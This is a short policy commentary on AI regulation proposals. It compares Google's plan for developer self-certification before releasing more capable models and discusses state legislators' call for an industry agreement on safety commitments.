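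Google's proposal falls between Anthropic's and Meta's. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would submit its own certification to a new body funded by industry and supervised by the government. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Google presents this as certification, not as a power for officials to block a release at their discretion. The proposal might catch careless companies if the body checked the evidence and rejected weak certifications, but most developers could support it if the body only collected forms.

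The state legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois safety laws asked leading developers for an agreement to act immediately instead of racing while governments catch up, according to a press release from the California Senate. Signing would mean more than the September statements if the agreement set dates, limits and outside checks. A company could reasonably refuse if its main rivals didn't sign, but it could publish the terms it would accept and name the rivals it was waiting for.
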